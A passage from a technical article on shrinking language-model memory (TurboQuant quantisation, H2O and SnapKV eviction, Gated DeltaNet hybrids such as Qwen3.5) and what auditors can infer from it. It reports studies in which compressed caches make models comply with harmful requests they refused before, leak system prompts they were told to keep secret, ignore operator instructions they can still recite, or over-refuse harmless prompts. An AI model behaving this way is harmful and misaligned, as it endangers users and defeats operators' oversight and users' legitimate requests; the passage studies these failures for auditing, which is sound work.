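The single search is attractive to an auditor because it keeps the log short. An entire answer needs 64 chunk numbers, whereas V4-Pro would need 30,720 entry numbers for every token. The auditor can also infer more from the fact that a chunk was not retrieved. If the model encodes segments separately, as it can to save time, the memory vectors of one segment hold no traces of another. A chunk that was neither retrieved nor in the recent window could then influence the answer only if another passage repeated its content. Within a retrieved chunk, however, the evidence is coarser than in V4, because the stored vectors represent whatever their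 segment contained and there is no formula for determining which words went into them.

A bad search also does more harm in MemOnce than in V4. When V4's indexer misses an entry, the search at the next layer or for the next token may find it. MemOnce selects its 64 chunks before it writes the first word, so if the penicillin allergy is in a chunk it didn't select, the model writes the whole prescription without that information.

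## TurboQuant and cache eviction: shrinking the cache after training

DeepSeek-V4 learned to use a compressed cache during training, but most models did not. An operator can make one of these models cheaper to serve in two main ways: quantisation, which stores each number in the cache in fewer bits, and eviction, which deletes cache entries that seem unimportant. Neither requires retraining, so an operator can apply them to a model whose developers tested it only with a full cache.

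### Rounding, and the trouble with outliers

A number stored in $b$ bits can take only $2^b$ values, which is 16 for 4 bits and 4 for 2 bits. A simple quantiser spaces $2^b$ levels evenly from the smallest to the largest number in a group, then stores each number as the index of its nearest level.

This works badly when a few channels (fixed positions in the key or value vectors) hold much larger numbers than the rest, as happens in many models. Suppose one channel runs from −15 to 15 and shares a 4-bit grid with another that stays between −0.9 and 0.9. The grid's 16 levels are 2 apart, starting at −15, so every number in the small channel is rounded to −1 or 1, which preserves only its sign.

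Giving each channel its own grid solves this, but every grid needs a scale, and the scales take up space too. *Read What Matters* (2026) describes KIVI, a common method that uses one scale per channel for keys and one per token for values, and leaves the most recent tokens at full precision. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) say in a Google blog post from March 2026, also called *TurboQuant*, that such scales add one or two bits per number.

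### TurboQuant on a four-number key

*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) avoids these scales by first making all vectors statistically alike. It multiplies each vector by the same random rotation matrix. Rotation changes a vector's coordinates but preserves lengths and dot products, so attention scores stay the same if the query is rotated too. It also spreads outliers across the coordinates. If one number in a 128-number vector is 10 and the rest are zero, the rotated numbers are typically around 0.9 in magnitude.

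After a random rotation, each coordinate of a vector of length one follows the same known distribution, whatever the original vector was. This distribution is close to a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. TurboQuant can therefore calculate the best rounding levels once, in advance. For 2 bits per coordinate, they are $\pm0.453/\sqrt d$ and $\pm1.51/\sqrt d$.

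As an example, take the key (9, 1, 3, 3), which has length 10, and the rotation

$$R=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With $d=4$, the levels are ±0.227 and ±0.755. (They are really meant for much longer vectors, and TurboQuant would draw $R$ at random.)

| Step | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key divided by its length | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After rotation | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
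| Nearest level | 0.755 | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| Rotated back, times 10 | 7.17 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

The cache stores four 2-bit indices and the length. For the query (1, 0, 0, 0), the true score is 9 and the reconstructed key gives 7.17.

This rounding usually makes scores too low. Each level is the average of the numbers that round to it, and replacing numbers with their averages shortens the vector. Zandieh and colleagues show that at 1 bit the average score is $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the true one. Their error figures imply about 88% at 2 bits and 97% at 3. Shrinking all the scores makes the attention weights more even, so the best match gets less weight.

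To remove this bias, TurboQuant spends one more bit per number on the remaining error, $r$, which here is (1.83, −1.64, 0.36, 0.36) with length 2.51. It draws $d$ random vectors $s_i$, again the same ones every time, and stores only the length of $r$ and the sign of each $s_i\cdot r$. When a query arrives, it estimates the missing part of the score as

$$q\cdot r\;\approx\;\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{d}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}\operatorname{sign}(s_i\cdot r)\,(s_i\cdot q)$$

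The signs flip any random vectors that point away from $r$, so that they all point towards it. The sum of many such vectors points roughly along $r$.

| Random vector $s_i$ | $s_i\cdot r$ | Stored sign | $s_i\cdot q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8) | 3.28 | + | 0.5 |
| (−0.7, 0.4, 1.1, −0.2) | −1.61 | − | −0.7 |
| (1.4, 0.6, −0.5, 0.1) | 1.43 | + | 1.4 |
| (−0.6, 0.9, −1.0, −1.3) | −3.40 | − | −0.6 |

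The sum is 0.5 + 0.7 + 1.4 + 0.6 = 3.2, which gives a correction of 2.5 and a score of 9.7. The score would average exactly 9 over many draws of the random vectors, with a typical error of about 1.3. Real keys have about 128 numbers, so the noise averages over more signs and is smaller.

### Does the correction help?

An unbiased score does not give an unbiased attention weight, because attention exponentiates the scores. If a score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, its exponential is too large on average by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. In the example, $\sigma$ is about 0.64 after division by $\sqrt d$, so the factor is about 1.23.

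Some engineers leave the correction out. *OScaR* (2026) tested a widely used open-source version of TurboQuant and dropped the step because it made the model perform worse. Zandieh and colleagues themselves found that the uncorrected version estimates scores better than the corrected one once it has enough bits.

Stretching the reconstructed vector also removes the bias. Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* that their 2022 method, EDEN, does this, and that uncorrected TurboQuant is EDEN with the stretching factor fixed at 1. In the example, the factor would be 1.20 and the score 8.6, which is closer to 9 than TurboQuant's 9.7. This takes 2 bits per number instead of 3, since the factor can be folded into the stored length. Ben-Basat and colleagues report that 2-bit EDEN is generally more accurate than 3-bit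 TurboQuant with the correction. They have an interest in the comparison, but they ran it with TurboQuant's published code, and the algebra is easy to check. In *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, Gao separately objects to how the TurboQuant paper describes and tests his earlier method, RaBitQ.

### "At least 6x"

Google's blog post claims perfect needle-test results with a cache "at least 6x" smaller. Starting from 16 bits, a sixfold saving leaves at most 2.67 bits per number. Zandieh and colleagues claim no loss of quality at 3.5 bits, and a marginal loss at 2.5. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long texts, were:

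| Bits per number | Saving | Average score | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | none | 50.06 | 26.55 |
| 3.5 | 4.6-fold | 50.06 | 26.00 |
| 2.5 | 6.4-fold | 49.44 | 24.80 |

So the paper supports shrinking the cache about 4.6 times without loss on this test. Its only setting that shrinks the cache sixfold loses some quality, mainly in summarisation. In the paper's needle test, on texts of up to 104,000 tokens, a cache shrunk fourfold matched the full cache. The paper also describes its 2.5-bit setting as 32 channels at 3 bits and 96 at 2 bits, which is an arithmetic slip because these average 2.25 bits.

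Zandieh and Mirrokni also say that compression to 3 bits causes no loss of accuracy. Independent tests contradict this for harder tasks. At Red Hat AI, Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested four models with 30 billion to over 200 billion weights for *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*. At 3 bits, a Qwen3 reasoning model lost about 20 points on difficult mathematics and coding. On MRCR, the retrieval test that DeepSeek used for V4, another Qwen3 model fell from 45.8 to 31.2, with most of the loss on texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The 4-bit version lost 1 to 4 points on most tests.

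The blog post's "up to 8x" speedup is for computing attention scores alone, compared with 32-bit keys. When Kurtić and colleagues measured whole models, every version of TurboQuant generated text at only 66–80% of the 16-bit cache's throughput, because the compressed numbers have to be converted back before use. They recommend FP8, an 8-bit format that recent GPUs can process directly. It halves the cache and hardly affected accuracy in their tests.

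An auditor can't tell from the name "TurboQuant" alone what a server is running. Operators may or may not use the one-bit correction, and some also leave part of the model uncompressed. *AnchorKV* (2026) mentions a reproduction that left the first two and last two layers uncompressed to match the published results. In a model with 32 layers, that would raise an average of 3.5 bits to about 5.1 and reduce the saving to 3.2-fold.

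### Eviction by accumulated attention

H2O, a method from 2023, is based on the observation that a small share of tokens receives most of the attention. It keeps a running total of the attention weight each token has received. When the cache is full, it deletes the entry with the lowest total, excluding the most recent tokens.

In this invented example, the cache has room for four entries, and the model has just read a fifth token. Each row shows one token's attention weights.

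| | Give | Ada | no | penicillin | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 1.0 | | | | |
| Ada | 0.6 | 0.4 | | | |
| no | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| penicillin | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| . | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

H2O keeps the full stop because it is recent, so it deletes "no". Later the user asks what to prescribe. With the full cache, the model would put a weight of 0.70 on "no", 0.15 on "penicillin" and 0.05 on each of the others. Without "no", the other weights grow, as in the "Ada" example, and the weight on "penicillin" rises to 0.50.

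The totals also favour early tokens, which have had more chances to receive attention. "Give" got its first 1.0 only because there was nothing else to attend to. More fundamentally, the method assumes that tokens which mattered before will keep mattering. *RetentiveKV* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear exception in models that read images, where parts of a picture get little attention until the model has to answer a question about them.

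V4's indexer can skip an entry for one token and select it for the next, but an evicted entry can't be recovered. Newer methods try to choose better which entries to evict. SnapKV uses only the attention from the end of the prompt, where the question usually is. AdaKV lets some attention heads keep more entries than others, and PyramidKV varies the number by layer. StreamingLLM ignores content and keeps the latest tokens and the first few, which attract a lot of attention whatever they are. RetentiveKV adds some of the evicted entries to a fixed-size array that later queries can still read.

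SnapKV's approach has a weakness if the question comes after compression. *AnchorKV* tested SnapKV, AdaKV and PyramidKV in a "query-aware" setting, where the question is available during compression. An operator who compresses a patient's record once and then answers a week of questions from it should expect worse results. Quantisation seems safer for exact recall. In Zandieh and colleagues' needle-in-a-haystack test, with each method limited to a quarter of the full cache, TurboQuant found the needle as reliably as the uncompressed model, while SnapKV and PyramidKV were less reliable.

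### Refusals that disappear while perplexity hardly moves

Engineers often check a compressed cache by measuring perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

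In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested whether eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights still refuse harmful requests when their cache is quantised. They took the requests that each model refused with a 16-bit cache and measured the share it complied with after quantisation. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by 3%, which few operators would worry about, but the model complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

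Other models behaved quite differently:

- Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits. Its perplexity also exploded, so an operator would have noticed.
- Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% at 3 bits, although its perplexity had risen to 31.
- Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2.

Judging by perplexity alone would therefore have missed the damage to Mistral and wrongly suggested damage to Llama, at least to its refusals. At 2 bits, some models also began to refuse harmless requests. Yi-9B's refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it complied with more than half of the unsafe prompts it used to refuse. It had apparently lost much of its ability to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones.

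Xu and colleagues say the mismatch arises because perplexity averages over everything the model represents, while refusal depends on a few directions in its internal vectors. If those directions lie in small channels, outliers can wipe them out, as in the 4-bit grid above. To test this, they compared one scale for a whole layer with a separate scale for each channel. Separate scales prevented most of the loss of refusals in Gemma and some other models, but helped less in others, either because the important channels were themselves outliers or because the damage was spread over many layers.

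Their strongest evidence comes from a causal intervention in which they quantised one layer at a time. Reducing only Qwen's first layer to 3 bits removed 68.8% of the model's refusals. Keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, or using finer scales, recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals in their tests.

These percentages don't apply to TurboQuant at the same number of bits, since most of them come from plain rounding, which handles outliers worse, but they are relevant to FP8. In the vLLM serving program, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one FP8 format (e5m2) and 7.1% with the more precise e4m3. vLLM's developers tested e4m3 and report accuracy close to that of an unquantised cache. Both findings may well be right, since the accuracy tests used different models and did not measure refusals.

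### Instructions lost unevenly

Eviction can do similar damage to instructions. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested prompts containing several instructions and found that, as the cache shrinks, some degrade much faster than others, until the model ignores them. Its main example is the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model. These often include an instruction to keep the prompt secret, but models became more likely to reveal it under compression. How much they leaked depended on the eviction method, the order of the instructions and whether the method deleted more entries from one instruction than from another.

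An average could hide this. Suppose a prompt has two instructions of 50 tokens each and the operator evicts half of the cache entries. The method might evict 25 from each instruction, or 5 from the first and 45 from the second. Both save the same amount of memory, but a test that scores only the first instruction would show a better result for the uneven split. The study found that simple changes to the eviction rules, which protect particular tokens or spread the deletions more evenly, reduce the problem.

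### What an auditor should test

Quantisation makes little difference to where an auditor should look, because each entry still belongs to a known token and anyone with the rotation matrix can undo the rotation. It also doesn't offer much privacy. Even at 2.5 bits per number, the eight-billion-weight model in the first section stores about 164,000 bits per token, far more than the 17 bits needed to identify the token.

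Eviction removes an entry, but usually only from some heads. SnapKV and AdaKV choose which entries to keep separately for each head, and the example model has 256 key-value heads across its layers. A log entry such as "token 812 evicted" is therefore ambiguous unless it also lists the heads from which the token was removed.

Even if all 256 did, later entries would still hold traces of the token, as they did of "Ada" in the first section. Evicting a patient's name after the model has read the record therefore doesn't erase it. To erase it, the operator would have to delete the name from the text and recompute every later entry. The MEMENTO experiments, described in a later section, measure how much information can survive this way.

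*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model made different decisions depending on whether it reused a saved cache or recomputed it from the same visible text, because the saved cache carried information from the context in which it was built. The survey recommends that audits record which model produced a cache and from what text.

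That record should also include the compression method and variant, the number of bits, the exempted layers and the eviction budget. If users get a model with a compressed cache, testing its refusals with a full cache tests a different system. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing a reloaded compressed cache with a full-precision one. Running the same harmful requests and multi-instruction prompts on both would be a good start and take little effort. The comparison should count the individual answers that change, because opposite changes cancel out in an average.

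## Qwen3.5: a fixed-size recurrent state beside attention

Quantisation and eviction both start from a cache with an entry for every token. Qwen3.5, a model family Alibaba released in 2026, keeps such a cache in only a quarter of its layers. The rest are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a recurrent state of fixed size. A model that mixes the two kinds of layer is called a hybrid.

### Writing to the state and reading from it

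Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) introduced this kind of layer in *Gated Delta Networks*. Like attention, it computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from each token, and it scales the query and key to length one. It then writes the value into a matrix $S$ under that key, and reads the matrix with the query:

$$S_t=\beta_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}+\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}),\qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

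The layer also computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the token, both between 0 and 1. The gate $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and the write strength $\beta_t$ sets how far the new value replaces whatever the state held under that key. $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1. The layer stores the value (5, 0) for Ada under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 5) for Ben under the key (0, 1). The keys are at right angles, so the two facts occupy separate columns:

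$$S_2=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

A query equal to Ada's key returns (5, 0), and one equal to Ben's key returns (0, 5). Now the layer has to store (8, 9) for Cara, whose key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with both. Before the write, this key already returns (3, 4), a blend of the other two values. The layer erases that and writes the new value:

$$S_3=S_2+\begin{pmatrix}8-3\\9-4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\3&9\end{pmatrix}$$

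| Query | Correct value | After two facts | After the third | If the layer only added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (8, 3) | (9.8, 5.4) |
| Ben | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (4, 9) | (6.4, 12.2) |
| Cara | (8, 9) | (3, 4) | (8, 9) | (11, 13) |

Cara's value is retrieved exactly, but Ada's and Ben's are now wrong. The last column shows results for older linear-attention layers, which add $v_tk_t^{\top}$ without erasing anything first. They get all three values wrong here.

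No other way of writing to the matrix could have stored all three facts, because Cara's key is 0.6 times Ada's plus 0.8 times Ben's. Any matrix that returns the right values for Ada and Ben must therefore return (3, 4) for Cara. At most $d$ keys of $d$ numbers can be at right angles to one another, and Yang and colleagues call the interference beyond that point "memory collisions". Qwen3.5's keys have 128 numbers, but the model can store more than 128 facts because it has many such matrices and later layers may recover the right word from a slightly wrong value. Still, it writes to every matrix once per token, or 100,000 times for a text of 100,000 tokens.

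The gate helps by clearing out old material, but it doesn't do so selectively, because $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything in the matrix at once. If $\alpha_t$ stayed at 0.999, a fact would fade to 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and to 0.005% after 10,000.

### The update as a gradient step

The rule for erasing and rewriting is called the delta rule, and it is also a step of ordinary neural-network training. Measure how badly the state recalls a value by the squared error

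$$L(S)=\tfrac12\lVert Sk_t-v_t\rVert^2$$

The gradient of this error with respect to $S$ is $(Sk_t-v_t)k_t^{\top}$. One step against the gradient, with step size $\beta_t$, gives

$$S-\beta_t(Sk_t-v_t)k_t^{\top}=S\left(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}\right)+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$$

which is the update without its gate. With the gate, the layer first shrinks the state by $\alpha_t$ and then takes the step, much as engineers shrink a network's weights during training to stop them growing. In the example the error for Cara was (−5, −5), and a full step removed it. With $\beta=0.5$, her key would have returned (5.5, 6.5), halfway between the old reading and the new value.

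So the layer trains a small linear model on the text as it reads, and the state is that model's weights. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, write the same update as a sum of corrections, which is useful for an audit:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+u_tk_t^{\top},\qquad u_t=\beta_t\left(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t\right)$$

Since each token adds one term, an auditor who logged every $u$, $k$ and $\alpha$ could split any reading into one contribution per token. For example, Ada's wrong reading, (8, 3), is the sum of (5, 0) from her own token and (3, 3) from Cara's. DeepSeek-V4's attention weights do not split this way, because they involve an exponential. The split is limited because each correction depends on what earlier tokens left in the state, and because a token's key and value already contain information from elsewhere in the text.

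The log would also be about 15 times as large as the attention layers' cache. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) puts the inputs needed to recompute the state of Qwen3.5-27B at 957 KiB per token, and the model's attention layers store 64 KiB per token.

### Recall limits, and why some attention stays

Yang and colleagues compared three update rules in models with 1.3 billion weights. DeltaNet has the delta rule but no gate, Mamba-2 has a gate but no delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet has both. In needle tests they scored:

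| Percentage correct | Passkey in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | Number in essays, 4,000 tokens | Long random code in essays, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 98.8 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet does best with repetitive filler because it never clears its state and there is little besides the needle to store. In real essays, its state fills up and other content interferes with retrieving the needle. Gated DeltaNet benefits from having both mechanisms, but it still failed to retrieve most of the long codes, and its score on numbers in essays fell to 29.6 at 8,000 tokens.

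On six sets of retrieval questions about real documents, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6, a transformer averaged 37.0, and two hybrids with some attention layers averaged 39.0 and 40.1. This comparison overstates how well the hybrids handle long text, because the inputs were at most 2,000 tokens long and the hybrids' 2,000-token attention window covered each input in full.

This weakness at exact recall is the usual reason for keeping some attention. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) cites an earlier study of 72 small models, in which models with three to six recurrent layers per attention layer efficiently reached a transformer's recall. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers per attention layer, which is the most attention within that range. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, two other Chinese models from 2026, use almost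 the same ratio.

The memory savings are still large. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers. At a million tokens, the attention layers need about 66 GB. If all 64 layers used attention, they would need 262 GB. The recurrent layers need 154 MB at any context length, as much as the attention layers store for about 2,350 tokens.

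Even that small state has more than enough capacity, in bits, for a million tokens. It holds about 38 million numbers, while a million tokens at 17 bits each take 17 million bits. The limit on recall comes from how the layer writes and reads, with every fact sharing the same matrices.

### Saved copies and deletions

A fixed-size state is not always faster than a KV cache. To generate each token, the model reads and rewrites the whole state, whereas it only reads the KV cache. Liou and colleagues found that in Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA hybrid, updating the states took longer than attention until texts reached about 100,000 tokens, with 256 requests running together. To reduce this time, they keep the inputs of up to 16 recent tokens in a buffer and rewrite the state only when the buffer is full. An auditor of such a system would find the latest few tokens stored separately from the state.

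The state is also more delicate than a cache. In a KV cache, rounding damages one entry. In a recurrent state the rounded numbers feed the next update, so errors can build up. Kvedaras and Rasymas rounded the states of Kimi-Linear-48B, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from 32 bits to 16. This alone shifted the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.045. (KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and is zero when they are identical.)

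Deleting text from a recurrent state is also harder than deleting it from a KV cache. An operator can remove the end of a conversation from a KV cache by dropping the last entries. This doesn't work for a recurrent state, because each update overwrites the previous version. To remove a sentence properly, the operator has to restore a copy saved before that sentence and reprocess all the later text.

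Serving systems save such copies for the same reason that they save KV caches. Wang and Wang's system saves them mainly at the ends of conversation turns, where 79–100% of the reusable text in their tests ended. A 32 GiB cache holds 105 to 208 of these copies. An investigator can use them to compare how the model behaves from the states just before and just after a disputed message. Because of these copies, resetting the current state doesn't delete the private text that went into it.

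### Titans: a small network as memory

If the state is a model that trains on the text, a more powerful model might store more. *Titans* (2025) replaces the matrix with a small neural network $f_W$, and updates the network's weights $W$ while the main model reads. Researchers call this approach test-time training. The error is now $\tfrac12\lVert f_W(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$, and the update is

$$m_t=\eta_t\,m_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla L(W_{t-1}),\qquad W_t=(1-\alpha_t)W_{t-1}+m_t$$

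Here $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old weights that the network discards. A large gradient means the network predicted the value badly, and *Titans* uses the gradient as a measure of surprise. The running term $m_t$ carries some of that surprise forward, because the tokens that follow a surprising one may matter without being surprising. The full design also has attention over a limited window, along with a set of learned vectors that stay the same for every text.

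*ATLAS* (2025), a successor to *Titans*, computes each update from a window of tokens, whereas *Titans* uses only the current token. *ATLAS* also uses the term "test-time memorisation", because the network typically keeps nothing it learned after the operator clears the memory.

*Titans* claims that its model works on texts of more than two million tokens, but this is hard to judge because the paper came without code. *Titans Revisited* (2025) tried to rebuild the model and found the original results difficult to reproduce because several design choices were unspecified. Yang and colleagues note that training a non-linear memory also requires compromises, such as updating it only once per chunk of text. By November 2026 the approach had not reached the leading open models. In Kvedaras and Rasymas's list of recent releases from the seven most-downloaded families, every recurrent state is a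 matrix of the Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 kind.

A matrix may be easier to audit than a network with a non-linear function between its layers. A reading from a matrix splits into one term per token, as Ada's did. A reading from such a network doesn't, because the effect of one token's update depends on all the others.

### What happens without one kind of layer

Borobia and colleagues tested what each type of layer does in a hybrid model by removing them separately from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.6 to 625 without the attention layers, and to 268,337 without the recurrent layers. On multiple-choice questions, both versions fell to about the level of guessing.

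The perplexities of 625 and 268,337 are not directly comparable, because the first comes from removing six layers and the second from removing 18. Skipping a layer also removes its feed-forward part, which has nothing to do with memory, so Borobia and colleagues removed random layers for comparison. Accuracy fell just as far, and perplexity after removing 18 random layers was even higher, averaging 1.7 million. Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154, mostly because of a single trial that included the first layer. The other trials averaged 350, compared with 625 for the six attention layers, so the attention layers mattered somewhat more than six typical ones.

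Falcon-H1-0.5B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, allows a fairer test because it runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer. Researchers can switch off either one and leave the rest of the layer intact. Perplexity rose 53-fold without Mamba-2 and 3.2-fold without attention, so small hybrids seem to rely on their recurrent half for ordinary prediction. But the prompts were short and each half was disabled entirely, so we can't separate the effect of losing what a half stores from the effect of losing its work on the current token.

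### Split-prefill: keeping one memory and dropping the other

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) separates the KV cache from the recurrent state with a method called split-prefill. The model first reads a context, such as a small dictionary or an instruction. The researchers then keep either the KV cache or the recurrent state, empty the other, and let the model read a question and answer it. All the layers keep working, and only the memory of the context changes.

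They used four short tasks. The model had to give the value for one key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, give the item at a certain position in a list of 4 to 10, follow an instruction to answer only in a certain language, or answer in the style of a persona such as a pirate. Each cell shows the percentage correct with both memories, with the KV cache alone, and with the recurrent state alone:

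| Task | Qwen3.5-4B | Falcon-H1-3B | Kimi-Linear-48B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 / 89 / 0 | 100 / 64 / 0 | 99 / 94 / 0 |
| List position | 100 / 98 / 0 | 96 / 83 / 0 | 95 / 91 / 0 |
| Language | 97 / 1 / 70 | 94 / 1 / 79 | 94 / 0 / 77 |
| Persona | 69 / 14 / 49 | 71 / 6 / 28 | 99 / 14 / 80 |

In the two main models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, the KV cache alone preserved 64–98% of full accuracy on exact retrieval, and the state alone preserved none of it. For language and persona, the state alone preserved more than the cache alone. A list of four items can hardly exceed the state's capacity, so lack of space does not explain the zeros. The state may still contain the items. Afendulev and colleagues trained no probes on it, and say they measured what each memory causes the model to do, which may differ from what it contains.

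The behavioural pattern is less uniform across all nine models tested. In Falcon-H1-7B, persona survived slightly better through the KV cache (29%) than through the state (25%). In Falcon-H1-34B, the figures were 33% and 18%, and the gap for language shrank to 25% through the cache and 41% through the state.

The language task also shows that a model can recall a fact without using it. When asked which language it should answer in, Qwen3.5-9B with only the KV cache gave the language's English name 90% of the time, but it answered ordinary questions in that language only 1% of the time. With only the recurrent state, it named the language in the language itself ("Français") 95% of the time. A hybrid model might therefore repeat an operator's instruction correctly and still ignore it, although these experiments covered only language and persona.

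Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the question arrives as one block of several tokens, so the model starts from an empty state. In such an experiment, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the restored state contains nothing. Afendulev and colleagues ran into this with one model, whose output was identical with the restored state and with an empty one. When they fed in the question one token at a time, the restored state changed the output. Anyone who tests a hybrid's memory should run this comparison first.

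### State-swap: two contexts in one memory

State-swap combines the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, where each context has its own dictionary and language instruction. This avoids the artificial condition that emptying a memory creates.

In Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of answers gave the value from the first context in the language of the second. The value followed the KV cache in nearly every case across all nine models. Answers matched the language of the second context less consistently, so the share with both properties fell to 95–96% in Qwen3.5-27B, 87–89% in Falcon-H1-7B and 71–72% in Falcon-H1-34B.

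This is strong causal evidence about which memory determines the value, at least for short contexts. It doesn't show that attention can supply the value alone, because the model also had an intact recurrent state from a context of the same form. The two memories also depend on each other. Recurrent layers helped compute the vectors from which higher attention layers made their keys and values, and attention layers helped compute the vectors from which higher recurrent layers made their states.

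### False recognition

To find out what the state does preserve, Afendulev and colleagues borrowed a test from the psychology of memory. The model reads a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and has to say whether the exact word "sleep" was in it. With both memories, the models almost never fell for this. With the state alone, they answered yes at these rates:

| Word in question | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
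|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 98% | 93% | 48% |
| Absent but related | 87% | 89% | 29% |
| Absent and unrelated | 10% | 1% | 1% |

The smaller models could identify the list's topic from the recurrent state, but not reliably which words were on it. With the KV cache alone, they accepted the related word in at most 1% of cases. The 27B model accepted it in 29% of cases with either memory alone, so it showed no difference between the two, but this result comes from a single run.

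A second test used lists containing words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight" and asked whether "sunlight" was on the list. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes 32% of the time, compared with 18% or 5% when only one half of the word had appeared. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but loses how they fit together. Their figures for the 27B model don't support this, because it said yes 52% of the time when both parts had appeared and 50% or 52% when only one had.

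The first test is more worrying for an audit. If a model can use only its recurrent state, its answer "yes, the record mentioned penicillin" may show only that the record mentioned antibiotics.

### Moving a cache from one model to another

Two months later, an experiment by Kvedaras and Rasymas at the web-hosting company Hostinger seemed to contradict the retrieval results. They wanted to hand a conversation from one model to another without the second model rereading it, so they trained a translator to convert the first model's memory into the second's format. The translator maps attention entries token by token. If the two models' recurrent states have the same shape, it copies and corrects them. Otherwise, it rebuilds them by running the second model's own update over predicted inputs.

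This works well between Qwen3.5-27B and its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. On a 64,000-token text, the newer model started to answer after 0.3 seconds, compared with 14.9 seconds for rereading. It found all 12 needles at that length and again at 128,000 tokens.

Transferring memory between models also transferred some behaviour. On one test, Qwen3.5 starts 32% of its answers with a stray space, and Qwen3.8 never does. When Qwen3.8 used a plain copy of Qwen3.5's states, 28% of its answers started with a stray space, and correcting the states removed the spaces. Qwen3.5 refused to reveal 6 of 100 harmless access codes when it used a translated memory from Qwen3.8. With their own memory, Qwen3.5 refused none and Qwen3.8 refused 2. The translator also converted the attention entries, so it is not certain that the state caused the refusals. Still, the results fit the finding that recurrence shapes how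 a model answers. Accuracy scores would not have revealed the stray spaces.

Kvedaras and Rasymas then emptied one half of the translated memory at a time. The model recovered no needles from the recurrent states alone, as in split-prefill, but it also recovered none from the attention entries alone. The researchers conclude that neither half is enough by itself.

### Why the two studies disagree

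The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because both studies used Kimi-Linear-48B. With its KV cache alone, it answered 94% of the dictionary questions in one study and found no needles in the other. Several other things differed:

| | Afendulev and colleagues | Kvedaras and Rasymas |
|---|---|---|
| Context | a short dictionary or list | 2,000 to 32,000 tokens |
| Task | one word or list item | a six-digit access code |
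| Memory | the model's own | translated from another model |
| Read after the emptying | the whole question | apparently only the marker that opens the answer |

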